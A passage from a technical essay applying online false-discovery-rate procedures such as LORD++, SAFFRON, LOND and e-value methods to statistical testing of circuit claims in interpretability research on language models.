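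A field that formally tests 20 circuit claims a year is much closer to STAMPEDE than to the stream of 1,000. If it can agree on a yearly maximum, Bonferroni at 0.05/20 = 0.0025 will be hard to beat unless a good share of the claims are true. Suppose a researcher compares a circuit with 100 random ones, and it is more faithful than 99% of random circuits overall. The circuit passes about 92% of the time at 0.0025, but only 37% of the time at 0.00027, the LORD++ level for a second test.

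Circuit researchers can increase power by sampling more random circuits, which is faster and less expensive than recruiting more patients for a trial. With 300 random circuits instead of 100, the same circuit would pass at either level almost every time. More comparisons help less with circuits that are only slightly better than the null allows.

FDR control also has less advantage over FWER control when discoveries are few. If a stream yields at most two discoveries, one false discovery makes the false discovery proportion at least 50%, so an FDR of 5% means at most a 10% chance of any false discovery. Statisticians who work on short streams of trials often choose FWER control. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) does so, citing an argument that FDR control does not comply with regulatory policy. For circuits, online FDR procedures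 would be most useful where software generates thousands of hypotheses.

### The order of the tests

If the STAMPEDE investigators had reported celecoxib first, with its p-value of 0.847, SAFFRON would have tested docetaxel at level 0.0020 and rejected one null hypothesis in total instead of two, even though the evidence about docetaxel would have been the same.

Effects of this kind were large in the platform-trial simulations. With four effective treatments among 15, SAFFRON found more of the effective ones than even Benjamini-Hochberg when they were tested first, but fewer than Bonferroni when they were tested last.

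Besides testing the most promising claims first, a researcher can give them prior weights, which Ramdas and colleagues introduced. The weights raise the test level for a promising claim but reduce the reward if it passes. A researcher can also retest a failed claim later with the same p-value, when test levels are higher. Robertson and colleagues allow the decision to retest to depend on whether the claim failed, but not on how narrowly it failed.

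Nobody plans the order of tests in a published literature, and authors can exploit this. The record of earlier tests determines the current test level, so an author who has already computed a p-value of 0.01 could wait until the level rises above 0.01 before submitting. The p-value would then no longer be valid given that record, and the guarantee would fail. To prevent this, a registry would have to fix each claim's place in the stream before anyone computed its p-value.

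### Alpha-death and piggybacking

Order matters most when true and false claims come in long runs, because a run of false claims can cause alpha-death and a run of true claims can cause piggybacking. The table shows the level of the next test after each kind of run, using default settings with α = 0.05 and, for the three newer procedures, a starting wealth of 0.025.

| Procedure | First test | After 40 failures with p-values above 0.5 | After 75 discoveries in a row |
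|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-investing, staking half | 0.023 | practically zero | 0.65 |
| LORD++ | 0.0013 | 0.00002 | 0.009 |
| SAFFRON | 0.0055 | 0.00001 | 0.5 |
| ADDIS | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.25 |

If a stream begins with clear failures, the test level falls below 0.000027, the limit for 100 random circuits, at the 37th test under LORD++ and at the 28th under SAFFRON. ADDIS ignores clear failures, so they never lower its test level, but failures with p-values between 0.25 and 0.5 would.

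LORD++ is the safest against piggybacking because its level never exceeds α. After 75 discoveries, it would still require a circuit to beat 97 of 100 random ones, while SAFFRON would require 91 and ADDIS 93. SAFFRON's level would drop below 0.05 only after five claims with p-values above 0.5. A field that moved from well-studied circuits to the raw output of an automated search could make several false discoveries before then, while its overall FDR stayed within the limit.

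Even LORD++ has a milder form of the problem. Ramdas and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests in which most effects were real, followed by 1,000 in which few were. Soon after the change, the share of recent discoveries that were false rose sharply.

### Decaying memory

To limit both problems, Ramdas and colleagues give old discoveries less weight. After T tests, a discovery made on test t counts as δ^(T − t), where δ is a number slightly below 1. The decaying-memory FDR is the expected value of

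(weighted number of false discoveries) / max(weighted number of discoveries, 1)

With δ = 0.99, a discovery loses half its weight in 69 tests. Mem-LORD++, a version of LORD++, controls the false discovery rate computed with these weights. It shrinks the rewards from old discoveries at the same rate, so an old run of successes no longer helps weak claims pass. In the simulation, it removed most of the spike in false discoveries with little loss of power.

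Forgetting alone does not solve alpha-death, because the wealth also shrinks. Ramdas and colleagues therefore let the procedure abstain from testing when wealth runs low. The weights of past discoveries decay during the pause, and once their total falls below a small threshold, the procedure restarts with its original wealth. In a simulated stream with 1% real effects, ordinary mem-LORD++ ran out of wealth and made no further discoveries, while the abstaining version recovered. The pause can be long, since with δ = 0.99 and their threshold of 0.1, the weight of a single discovery takes about 230 time steps to fall below the threshold, or more than four years if a step is a week. They also mention a simpler alternative, restarting on fixed dates such as the beginning of each year.

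Both remedies suit a scientific literature less well than an internet company, because old circuits stay in use, whereas the company cares mainly whether its recent product decisions were right. After 500 further tests, a discovery such as the IOI circuit would have less than 1% of its original weight, so it would barely affect the decaying-memory FDR even if it were false. Restarts also let errors accumulate. If every claim were false, a procedure that restarted each year with α = 0.05 could have up to a 64% chance of making at least one false discovery within 20 years.

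## Dependence between tests on the same models and data

The FDR guarantees for LORD++ and SAFFRON assume independent tests, but tests of circuit hypotheses rarely are. Researchers study a few public models, often reuse the same prompts, and base new claims on old ones.

### How circuit tests come to depend on one another

Two tests on the same model are independent if each uses fresh prompts and fresh random comparison circuits, even if the circuits being tested share heads. The weights of GPT-2 Small, for example, are fixed, so a null hypothesis about them is either true or false, and its p-value varies only because the researcher samples prompts and comparison circuits. The shared model matters when a claim is about more than one set of weights. He et al. found that training runs with different random seeds can solve the same task with different numbers of heads. A researcher who generalises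 from one run to all such networks has a sample of one, and every other claim tested on that run is exposed to the same peculiarities.

Shared prompts create dependence between tests, because a set that happens to contain easy sentences raises the score of every circuit tested on it. Shared heads strengthen this dependence, because two circuits with most of their heads in common tend to succeed and fail on the same sentences. The dependence is strongest when one circuit contains nearly all of another.

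Comparing circuits with the same random circuits has a similar effect. Suppose two equally faithful circuits are each more faithful than exactly 90% of random circuits, which is the boundary of the sufficiency test's null hypothesis. Each has a 2.4% chance of passing at level 0.05. Both pass 0.06% of the time if the researcher compares them with separate sets of 100 random circuits, but 2.4% of the time if the researcher uses the same set for both, because they then always pass or fail together.

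Researchers also refine earlier claims, for example by proposing a smaller circuit inside one that has just passed a test. If they reuse the prompts, the new p-value depends on the old one, and the same data both suggest and test the new claim. Finally, several groups may test claims at the same time, so nobody knows all the earlier results when choosing the significance level for the next test.

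### Fifty real circuits and fifty nulls

Suppose a field tests 100 claims at level 0.05. Fifty describe real circuits, which the tests always detect, and the other fifty are true nulls. The tests of the nulls could be independent, or they could be perfectly correlated, so that either all fifty give false positives or none does.

| | Independent nulls | Perfectly correlated nulls |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of false discoveries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
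| mFDR | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| FDR | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Chance that at least 20% of discoveries are false | below one in a million | 5% |

The correlated field has a lower FDR, but one time in twenty it ends up with 100 discoveries, half of them false. The FDR averages over all the ways the field's history could have gone, so a low FDR doesn't rule out a large share of false discoveries in the history that actually happens.

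False discovery exceedance (FDX) is the probability that the false discovery proportion ever reaches a chosen limit, such as 20%. Robertson and colleagues consider it most useful when tests are few or strongly correlated, since the proportion can then be far from its average. They describe a procedure called supLORD that controls the FDX if the p-values are conditionally super-uniform. Users choose how many discoveries must come before the guarantee begins, and a later start gives more power. Researchers could ask, for example, for 95% confidence that fewer than a fifth of their field's discoveries will be false at any time after the thirtieth. However, the perfectly correlated nulls violate supLORD's condition, because once one of them passes, the next is certain to pass.

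The other measure is SupFDR, the expected value of the highest false discovery proportion that the field reaches. Unlike the final FDR, it depends on the order of the tests. If the fifty real circuits are tested first, the proportion can only rise during the fifty null tests that follow, so the SupFDR equals the final FDR. If the nulls are tested first, any discovery among them brings the proportion to 100%. This happens in 92% of histories with independent nulls and in 5% with perfectly correlated ones. The real discoveries that follow dilute these early errors, so the final FDR is the same in either order.

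Readers may consult a literature at a moment that depends on its results, such as when someone writes a survey just after the hundredth discovery or just after a surprising one. Fischer and colleagues show that if the SupFDR is at most 5%, the FDR is also at most 5% at any moment a reader chooses from the results so far. By Markov's inequality, the same bound on the SupFDR means that the false discovery proportion has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching one half. Even if the FDR is at most 5% at every such moment, the SupFDR can be as high as 20%.

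### Assumptions about dependence

Independence is the strongest of the usual assumptions. Circuit researchers can meet it by drawing new prompts and new random circuits for every claim, as long as they do not test a claim on data they used to choose its details.

Positive regression dependence allows p-values to rise and fall together. *The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) defines it formally using events that larger p-values can only make more likely, such as "at most three claims pass". For any true null, the probability of any such event, given that the null's p-value is at most x, must never fall as x rises. For one-sided tests on jointly normal measurements, this holds exactly when no true null's measurement is negatively correlated with any other measurement.

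Comparing several circuits with the same random circuits satisfies this assumption if the prompts are treated as fixed, because the more of the 100 random circuits the first candidate beats, the more the second tends to beat. The assumption can fail when the prompts are sampled, because if two circuits work on different kinds of sentence, a sample that favours one disadvantages the other.

Under local dependence, a p-value can depend in any way on recent p-values but must be independent of older ones. Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan (2020) argue in *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses* that this is often realistic, since tests close together in time tend to share data. In circuit research, this assumption fails while researchers keep reusing the same public prompt set, but it would hold if a benchmark replaced all its prompts every few months.

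Conditional super-uniformity requires a true null's p-value to remain valid given the earlier decisions. Sharing data between tests easily breaks this requirement. Suppose researchers use one set of prompts to test whether circuit A is more faithful than circuit B, and then whether B is more faithful than A. With one-sided tests on a normally distributed difference, the two p-values add up to 1. If the first test is not significant at the 0.05 level, the second p-value must be below 0.95. For equally faithful circuits, the chance that the second test is significant at 0.05 then rises only slightly, from 5% to 5.3%. The violation is much larger for the two equally faithful circuits tested against the same random circuits, where a discovery on the first raises the chance of one on the second from 2.4% to 100%.

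*Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (Fisher, 2021) shows that a continuous p-value can satisfy the condition in only two ways. Either it is independent of the information that set its level, or it wastes power because another valid p-value is never larger and sometimes smaller. Retesting a failed claim with its old p-value wastes power in this way. If the claim failed at 0.01, a true null passes a retest at 0.05 with probability 0.04/0.99, or 4.0%, when validity would allow 5%. So although the proof for alpha-investing does not formally require independence, tests that make full use of their data come close to needing it.

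Under arbitrary dependence, each p-value has to be valid only on its own, and the p-values may be related in any way.

| Assumption | Procedures and the error rate they control | Circuit tests that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | LORD++ and SAFFRON: FDR | Fresh prompts and random circuits for each claim |
| Positive regression dependence | LOND: FDR | Several circuits against the same random circuits, on fixed prompts |
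| Local dependence | LORD++ and SAFFRON with conflict sets: mFDR | Batches of claims, with fresh data for each batch |
| Conditional super-uniformity | Alpha-investing, LORD++ and SAFFRON: mFDR; supLORD: FDX | Claims whose test data had no influence on their levels |
| Arbitrary dependence | Alpha-spending: FWER; reshaped LOND: SupFDR | Any claims chosen before seeing the test data |

The three assumptions in the middle cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest. A long stream in which every pair of measurements has a correlation of 0.5 meets positive regression dependence but not local dependence. The tests of the two opposite claims about circuits A and B meet local dependence if no other test uses their prompts, but they violate positive regression dependence because they are negatively related. Assumptions can also be used together. Fisher proves that LORD++ and SAFFRON control the ordinary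 FDR, as well as the mFDR, when the p-values are both conditionally super-uniform and positively dependent in a sense close to the one above.

LOND, which stands for "levels based on number of discoveries", is simpler than LORD++. Its level for test t is

α_t = α × γ(t) × (number of discoveries so far + 1)

where γ is again a list of fractions that add up to at most one. This is alpha-spending multiplied by a factor that grows with each discovery, so LOND never has less power than alpha-spending with the same list. If a field expects at most 20 claims and divides α equally, the level is the Bonferroni level of 0.0025 until the first discovery, 0.005 after it and 0.0075 after the second. Robertson and Wason recommend this version for streams of fewer than 100 tests with few real effects. For a yearly list of circuit claims, it looks like the best default among the p-value procedures, since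 it costs nothing compared with Bonferroni and tolerates positive dependence.

### Correlated tests in simulations

A procedure may keep its error rate low even when its proof does not apply. Robertson and Wason simulated streams of 50, 100 and 1,000 tests in which every pair of measurements had a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5. The error rates of LORD++ and LOND stayed at or below the 5% target in every setting.

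With 1,000 correlated tests, SAFFRON's FDR rose above 5% whenever fewer than half of the effects were real, and peaked at about 8% when about 5% were real. With 100 tests the excess was slight, and with 50 there was none. Robertson and Wason think that correlation distorts SAFFRON's estimate of how many nulls are true. When correlated nulls happen to produce few large p-values, SAFFRON overestimates the number of real effects and sets its significance levels too high. The excess appeared with two-sided tests and normally distributed effect sizes, but not in their two settings with one-sided tests.

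These results are somewhat reassuring about LORD++, although a correlation of 0.5 is modest for circuits that share most of their heads and all of their prompts. The results also concern only the average. In the example of the fifty nulls, the average fell even as a very bad outcome became much more likely.

### Tests that overlap in time

LORD++ sets each level from the results of all earlier tests, but a group that starts work on a circuit today cannot know how other groups' unfinished tests will turn out. Ignoring those tests can push the FDR above its target. If 400 groups started at once, each would use the level for a first test, which is 0.00125 with the settings used earlier. If all 400 null hypotheses were true and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false discovery would be 39%. When Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan simulated overlapping tests, ignoring the unfinished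 ones kept the FDR below 5% only if at least 40% of the effects were real.

Their solution is to give each test a conflict set. It contains every earlier test that is still running and every earlier test whose p-value might depend on the new one. The procedure sets the new level as if none of the tests in the conflict set had made a discovery. For LORD++, it keeps the following estimate at or below α:

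(sum of all levels so far) / max(discoveries outside the conflict set, 1)

The procedure grants the usual reward for a discovery only after that discovery leaves the conflict set. The earlier LORD++ example had discoveries on the second and fourth tests. If each test conflicts with the two before it, the levels change as follows.

| Test | Level without conflicts | Level with conflicts |
|---|---|---|
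| 3 | 0.00148 | 0.00023 |
| 4 | 0.00046 | 0.00019 |
| 5 | 0.00290 | 0.00141 |
| 6 | 0.00088 | 0.00041 |

Larger conflict sets delay rewards longer. If every test conflicts with all earlier ones, no reward ever arrives and the procedure becomes alpha-spending.

Two of the conditions are hard to meet in circuit research. First, a test that has left the conflict set must not return to it. If one group tests a circuit on a public set of prompts and another group uses the same prompts four years later, the first test must stay in the conflict set of every test in between. A popular benchmark with fixed prompts would therefore push the whole field towards alpha-spending. Second, the proof assumes that the time a test takes is unrelated to its p-value. Groups that write up successes quickly and leave failures unreported would violate this assumption.

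Batches avoid the first problem. A benchmark could accept claims for three months, test them all on one set of prompts, and then replace the prompts and random circuits. Claims within a batch would conflict with one another but not with earlier batches. If the claims within each batch are positively dependent, Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues offer a more powerful method that also controls the FDR. It applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to each batch at the level

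α × γ(t) × (batch size + earlier discoveries) / batch size

With 30 earlier discoveries, a batch of 20 claims gets 2.5 times its basic share of α. Running Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% on every batch without this adjustment often pushed the overall FDR far above 5% in their simulations.

If groups control their own error rates without coordinating, the error rate of their pooled results is not necessarily controlled. Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan present it as an advantage of the mFDR that it stays controlled under pooling, while the FDR does not. This is true of the plain ratio of expected false discoveries to expected discoveries, but not of the version they define, which counts zero discoveries as one in the denominator. Suppose 20 groups each test one true null at level 0.05. Each has an mFDR of 5% under their definition. Together they expect one false discovery, and the expected denominator is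 only 1.36, so the pooled mFDR is 74%. Groups that publish one or two circuits a year are close to this case.

### Reshaped LOND

Researchers who don't know how their tests depend on one another need a procedure that works under arbitrary dependence. Ordinary LOND lacks this guarantee but can be corrected to provide it. LOND rejects the null hypothesis of test t only if the p-value is at most α × γ(t), the test's basic share, times the number of discoveries so far, counting this one.

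- A p-value between 0 and c can pass as the only discovery. If the null is true, the false discovery proportion is then 100%.
- A p-value between c and 2c can pass only if there are at least two discoveries, so this false discovery adds at most 1/2 to the proportion.
- A p-value between 2c and 3c needs at least three discoveries and adds at most 1/3, and so on up to t.

A true null's p-value falls in each of these intervals with probability c if it is evenly spread. In the worst case, the other tests always supply exactly the minimum number of discoveries, and the null adds c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t) to the FDR. Reshaped LOND divides the level by that sum, which is called the t-th harmonic number:

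α_t = α × γ(t) × (number of discoveries so far + 1) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t)

Each true null then adds at most c, and the shares of all the tests add up to at most α. Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan proved that this controls the FDR under arbitrary dependence, and Fischer and colleagues later proved that it also controls the SupFDR.

The harmonic number grows slowly, from 2.9 at the tenth test to 5.2 at the hundredth and 7.5 at the thousandth, but the penalty still cancels the benefit of the first few discoveries. Reshaped LOND needs at least two discoveries by the tenth test, five by the hundredth or seven by the thousandth to set a higher level than alpha-spending with the same γ values. With the γ values from the LORD++ example and 80 earlier discoveries, ordinary LOND tests the thousandth claim at 0.00015, while reshaped LOND tests it at 0.00002, which is below the smallest p-value that 100 random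 circuits can give.

In Robertson and Wason's simulations, procedures designed for arbitrary dependence had much less power than their ordinary versions. In one set of 100 tests, plain Bonferroni with a known maximum number of tests found more real effects than the arbitrary-dependence versions of either LOND or LORD, unless at least a quarter of the effects were real. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) recovers some of the lost power with two improved versions of reshaped LOND. Both use evidence left over from earlier tests to raise later levels, and still control the SupFDR under arbitrary dependence. Both found more real effects than the original in simulated streams of 200 correlated tests, and one is fast enough for streams of thousands.

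### Choosing a hypothesis on the data that test it

Arbitrary dependence means that p-values may be related in any way, but each one must still be valid. A p-value is not valid if researchers chose the hypothesis by looking at the same data they used to test it.

Suppose a researcher scores all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small on one set of prompts, and none of them has the hypothesized function. The researcher submits only the head with the smallest p-value, as the first claim in a stream under reshaped LOND, where it is tested at level 0.0025. If the 144 p-values are independent, the smallest is below that level 30% of the time. The harmonic penalty does not correct for the search through 144 candidates, since it is 1 for the first test and only 7.5 for the thousandth. If the researcher had entered all 144 heads in the stream in an order fixed beforehand, the chance of any false discovery would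 have been at most 5%, however the p-values were related.

The distinction also determines what researchers may do after seeing earlier results. Under reshaped LOND, they may drop a planned test and forfeit its share of α, because the limit on what each null adds to the FDR holds regardless of which other tests they run, but they cannot freely move that share to a claim that looks promising on the same prompts.

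Fisher (2021), in *Online Control of the False Discovery Rate under "Decision Deadlines"*, gives a procedure that lets researchers use earlier results to choose which claim to test next. Suppose they want the first result to decide whether they test claim 2 or claim 3 next. They list the tests as 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and give a third of α to claim 1. After seeing its result, they assign the other two thirds either to the second and third places (claim 2, then claim 3) or to the third and fourth (claim 3, then claim 2). The reshaped form of the procedure works under arbitrary dependence, but each true null's p-value must still be valid given the results that the researchers used to set that test's share of α.

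Fresh data meet that requirement, so choosing a circuit on one set of prompts and testing it on another works here too. If a researcher refines the claim after seeing the second set, the refined claim must be tested on a third. Xu and colleagues mention language-model agents that propose hypotheses, analyse data and then propose more. An agent that searches for circuits this way could use up a fixed set of prompts within minutes.

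New IOI prompts are easy to generate, but suitable passages may be rare for behaviours that occur in ordinary text. New sentences from the old IOI templates are a valid test of a claim about those templates, but testing a claim about indirect objects in general requires templates that were not used to find the circuit.

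## Online testing with e-values

Researchers can avoid reshaped LOND's harmonic penalty and still allow arbitrary dependence if they measure evidence with e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null.

### A bet against the null hypothesis

One can read an e-value as the payoff of a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the bet returns at most a dollar on average. A payoff of 50 dollars means that either the researcher was lucky or the null is false.

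In the sufficiency test, for example, suppose the researcher draws random circuits one by one, and the stake grows by 10% whenever the candidate is more faithful than the random circuit and shrinks by 90% otherwise. If the candidate is more faithful than exactly 90% of random circuits, each draw multiplies the stake by 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 on average, so the bet is fair. If the true percentage is lower, the bet loses money on average. After 100 draws, one dollar becomes $114 if the candidate beats 98 of the random circuits, and 94 cents if it beats 96.

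To test at level α, the researcher rejects the null if the e-value E is at least 1/α, which is 20 for a level of 0.05. By Markov's inequality, the probability of rejecting a true null is then at most α. The proof counts a rejection as 1 and a non-rejection as 0. The product α × E is at least 1 when the test rejects and at least 0 otherwise, so it is never smaller than the count. The probability of rejecting is therefore at most the expected value of α × E, which is at most α under a true null because E then has an expected value of at most 1.

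### Running bets and early stopping

A researcher can also bet on one prompt after another, staking all the money each time. If the null is true, the expected wealth after the next prompt is at most the current wealth, whatever has happened so far. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality. To see why, suppose the researcher stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. No stopping rule can make such a bet profitable on average, so the expected final wealth is still at most 1, and Markov's inequality gives the bound. The researcher may therefore look at the result after every prompt and stop at any time. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2023) cites a proof that every admissible sequential test of this kind, meaning one that no other test matches everywhere and beats somewhere, must come from such a running bet.

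Asiaee used running bets to compute the confidence bounds for the IOI circuit, but did not go on to control the FDR with e-values. The following e-value for a stream of circuit claims is therefore only an illustration. The null hypothesis is that the circuit's mean recovery is at most 0.90. The researcher draws fresh prompts, records a recovery score between 0 and 1 for each, and multiplies the factors

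1 + λ × (score − 0.90)

where λ is the size of the bet. The researcher may change λ from prompt to prompt, but must choose it before seeing the next score.

For this null hypothesis, λ must not be negative, because a negative bet increases the wealth when scores fall below 0.90. With λ = −0.5, a circuit that scored 0.70 on every prompt would multiply the wealth by 1.1 each time. The wealth would exceed 20 after 32 prompts, and a bad circuit would pass the test. Asiaee lets λ range from −0.5 to 0.5 because a confidence interval must exclude means that are too high as well as too low. For the one-sided claim, λ must lie between 0 and 1/0.90, or about 1.11, since a larger bet could make the wealth negative.

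Suppose a circuit scores 0.972 on every prompt, which is the average for the 13-head IOI circuit. With λ = 0.5, the wealth grows by 3.6% per prompt and reaches 20 after 85 prompts. The actual IOI circuit needed 102 prompts because its scores varied and the bets started at zero. With λ = 1, the wealth would reach 20 after 44 prompts, but a single score of zero would reduce it by 90%, compared with 45% at λ = 0.5.

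The same bets give a confidence sequence, an interval that is updated as data accumulate and contains the true mean at every moment with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The researcher bets separately against each possible mean between 0 and 1 and keeps those for which the bet's wealth has never reached 20. The bet against the true mean is fair, so by Ville's inequality its wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. After 2,000 prompts, the lower end of the interval was 0.966 for the 13-head circuit and 0.953 for a 7-head version.

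Authors who want to enter a claim in an online procedure should report the exact wealth, not just that it passed 20, because later tests in a stream require much more. Groups can also combine their results by multiplying their wealth. If one group stops at 20 and another continues on fresh prompts, starting from 1 and reaching 25, the combined e-value is 500.

### e-LOND

Xu and Ramdas devised e-LOND, which uses the same level as LOND, α_t = α × γ(t) × (number of discoveries so far + 1). The t-th test yields a discovery if its e-value is at least 1/α_t. The table uses α = 0.1 and γ(t) = 6/(π²t²), whose values sum to 1. The last column shows how many prompts the circuit with a constant score of 0.972 would need at λ = 0.5.

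| Test | Discoveries before it | Required e-value | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 16 | 80 |
| 10th | 3 | 411 | 171 |
| 100th | 30 | 5,300 | 243 |

The required e-value grows more than three-hundredfold, but the number of prompts needed only triples, because the wealth of a good circuit grows exponentially with the number of prompts. Reshaped LOND can also use these e-values, since 1/E is a valid p-value, but it would require e-values of about 1,200 at the tenth test and 27,500 at the hundredth.

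The proof of FDR control is short. Suppose a true null at position i becomes a discovery. It then adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion, where R is the current number of discoveries. Its e-value was at least 1/α_i, so 1 is at most α_i × E_i. R is at least the number of discoveries before test i, plus one. The null therefore adds at most

α_i × E_i / (discoveries before test i + 1) = α × γ(i) × E_i

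The number of discoveries cancels, leaving a term with an expected value of at most α × γ(i). These shares add up to at most α. The argument does not rely on any relationship between E_i and the other tests. The bound also holds simultaneously at every point in the stream, so e-LOND controls the SupFDR too.

E-values rule out the worst case behind the harmonic number, in which the other tests always supply just enough discoveries for a null's p-value to pass. Under the null, an e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so it cannot have a good chance of passing at every threshold that the number of discoveries might set. The reciprocal of a p-value spread evenly between 0 and 1 is not an e-value, because its expected value is infinite.

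Each e-value must still be valid on its own, and stopping early can make it invalid when claims share prompts. The level α_t of a new test depends on earlier discoveries. If those discoveries used the same prompts, the level contains information about scores the researcher has not yet seen, so stopping as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α_t no longer guarantees a valid e-value. When claims share prompts, the researcher should fix the number of prompts in advance and choose each bet using only the circuit's own earlier scores.

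Xu and Ramdas simulated 1,000 tests in which each test's data were correlated with those of its neighbours. e-LOND always found more real effects than reshaped LOND. It also found more than LORD with conflict sets once the correlation reached 150 to 250 tests on either side, depending on effect size. However, the p-values came from the same kind of bounds as the e-values, so they were no sharper as evidence.

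### e-LORD and e-SAFFRON

e-LOND fixes its γ values before the stream begins. The e-LORD procedure of Zhang and colleagues can change them as results come in:

α_t = ω_t × (budget left) × (number of discoveries so far + 1)

Here ω_t is the share of the remaining budget that the researcher uses on test t. The budget starts at α, and each test reduces it by its level divided by one plus the number of earlier discoveries. Unlike in alpha-investing, discoveries never refill the budget, but they reduce the fraction of its level that each later test uses up. After nine discoveries, that fraction is a tenth.

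e-LORD needs a stronger assumption than e-LOND because ω_t may depend on earlier decisions. Given those decisions, a true null's e-value must have an expected value of at most 1. This condition is the counterpart of conditional super-uniformity for p-values. It holds for claims tested on fresh prompts but may fail when claims share prompts.

In a simulated time series of 500 tests with 40% real effects and a target FDR of 5%, e-LORD found 70% of the effects and e-LOND found 31%. With 1,000 tests, they found 70% and 24%. Much of e-LORD's advantage probably comes from knowing the length of the stream. Zhang and colleagues recommend a starting share of about 1/T for a stream of T tests. When they used 1/√T instead, e-LORD found 22% of the effects in 500 tests, fewer than e-LOND.

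The adaptive part of the rule seems to matter less. Failures raise the share and discoveries lower it, but with the usual settings each increase is half the size of the previous increase, and the same goes for decreases. After about ten failures and ten discoveries, the share is very close to its starting value, and e-LORD then acts almost like e-LOND with a slowly shrinking list of γ values. A researcher who knows roughly how many tests there will be can give e-LOND such a list from the start and keep the guarantee under arbitrary dependence.

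The choice of list greatly affects the e-value required for a discovery. Take α = 0.05 and suppose that 100 of the first 250 tests in a stream of 500 were discoveries. The next test requires an e-value of 163 with a constant share of 1/500, and about 20,500 with the list 6/(π²t²). The comparison reverses for the first test, which requires 10,000 with the constant share and only 33 with 6/(π²t²).

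e-SAFFRON modifies e-LORD in the way that SAFFRON modifies LORD++. With the recommended setting, it starts with 90% of the budget and charges only for tests whose e-value is below 10. In the two simulations it found about 71% of the effects, barely more than e-LORD. On half-hourly counts of New York taxi passengers, where the aim was to detect unusual periods such as Thanksgiving, e-SAFFRON made 46 discoveries, e-LORD 47 and e-LOND 33.

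Zhang and colleagues also prove that the same budget rules work with conditionally super-uniform p-values. Under that condition, the rules control the FDR itself, whereas alpha-investing controls only the mFDR. Circuit researchers who use fresh data for every claim and already have good p-values could therefore use these rules without converting them to e-values.

### Online e-closure and donation

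e-LOND's proof allows for the possibility that every null hypothesis is true. When some are false, part of the error budget goes unused. In March 2026 Xu and colleagues published two ways to use it, both valid under arbitrary dependence.

Online e-closure considers every set of hypotheses that could be the set of true nulls. For each set, it computes a combined e-value, weighting the first member's e-value by γ(1), the second's by γ(2), and so on. For the set containing hypotheses 2 and 3, the combined e-value is γ(1) × E_2 + γ(2) × E_3. A list of discoveries is acceptable if, whichever set is the set of true nulls, the list's false discovery proportion is at most α times that set's combined e-value. The combined e-value of the actual set of true nulls has an expected value of at most 1, so the FDR is at most α. Online e-closure improves on e-LOND because e-LOND always gives the hundredth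 hypothesis the small weight γ(100), while e-closure gives it γ(1) in any set where it comes first. Sets that also contain earlier hypotheses have large combined e-values when the evidence against those hypotheses is strong.

Donation moves evidence from earlier tests to the new one. Each earlier e-value can give up to 1, weighted by its γ value, but a discovery may not give so much that it would stop being a discovery. True nulls as a group can receive only what false nulls give, and each false null gives at most its own share of the budget. The total for the true nulls therefore still has an expected value of at most 1. If W is the weighted amount available, the level becomes

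α_t = (e-LOND level) / (1 − α × (discoveries so far + 1) × W)

and if the denominator is zero or negative, any e-value passes.

The table shows the e-value that each procedure requires, with α = 0.1 and the γ values used above for e-LOND.

| Test | e-LOND | With donation | With e-closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd, after a failure with e-value 1 | 66 | 62 | 62 |
| 2nd, after a discovery with a very large e-value | 33 | 29 | 8 |
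| 11th, after ten such discoveries | 181 | 0 | 1.5 |

The last row is an extreme case of piggybacking. After ten very strong discoveries, donation would accept an eleventh circuit with no evidence. This does not violate the guarantee, because one false discovery in eleven is 9%, within the 10% target, but the eleventh claim would be worthless to a reader. Plain e-LOND avoids this problem because, with these γ values, the t-th test always requires an e-value of at least 16 × t. A registry that used either improvement could also refuse every claim with an e-value below, say, 20 without affecting the FDR guarantee.

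E-closure takes much more computation than donation. The number of possible sets of true nulls doubles with each test, but Xu and colleagues found a shortcut for e-closure that needs on the order of t² steps for the t-th decision. Donation needs on the order of log t. On streams of up to 3,000 tests, run on a single processor thread, the time for e-closure rose to about an hour, while donation took milliseconds. The difference hardly matters for circuits, because extracting a single Pythia circuit took about ten GPU hours.

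In simulations with 200 correlated tests, e-closure's lead over donation grew as the share of real effects rose. But on the taxi data, donation made 16 discoveries inside the periods marked as unusual, compared with 10 for e-closure and 8 for e-LOND. Xu and colleagues caution that the scores in the taxi example have not been proven to be e-values, so these counts illustrate power but do not confirm error control.

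They also apply donation to online e-BH, a procedure by Fischer and colleagues that can later turn a failure into a discovery but never the reverse. Under online e-BH, the e-value required at position i is 1/(α × γ(i) × r), where r is the total number of discoveries including the new one. Suppose the tenth circuit has an e-value of 300. With three earlier discoveries, the requirement is 411 and the circuit fails. Once there are five other discoveries, the requirement drops to 274 and the circuit becomes a discovery without any new experiment on it.

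### The loss of power compared with p-values

E-values are valid in more situations than p-values, but they usually make a single test less powerful. The following figures are for one normally distributed measurement with a true effect of three standard deviations, the effect size Xu and colleagues used in their simulations. The e-value is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the measurement is with that effect and without it. The levels come from the e-LOND example.

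| Test | LOND with p-values | Reshaped LOND with p-values | e-LOND with likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 93% | 93% | 71% |
| 10th, after 3 discoveries | 57% | 44% | 31% |
| 100th, after 30 discoveries | 29% | 17% | 9% |

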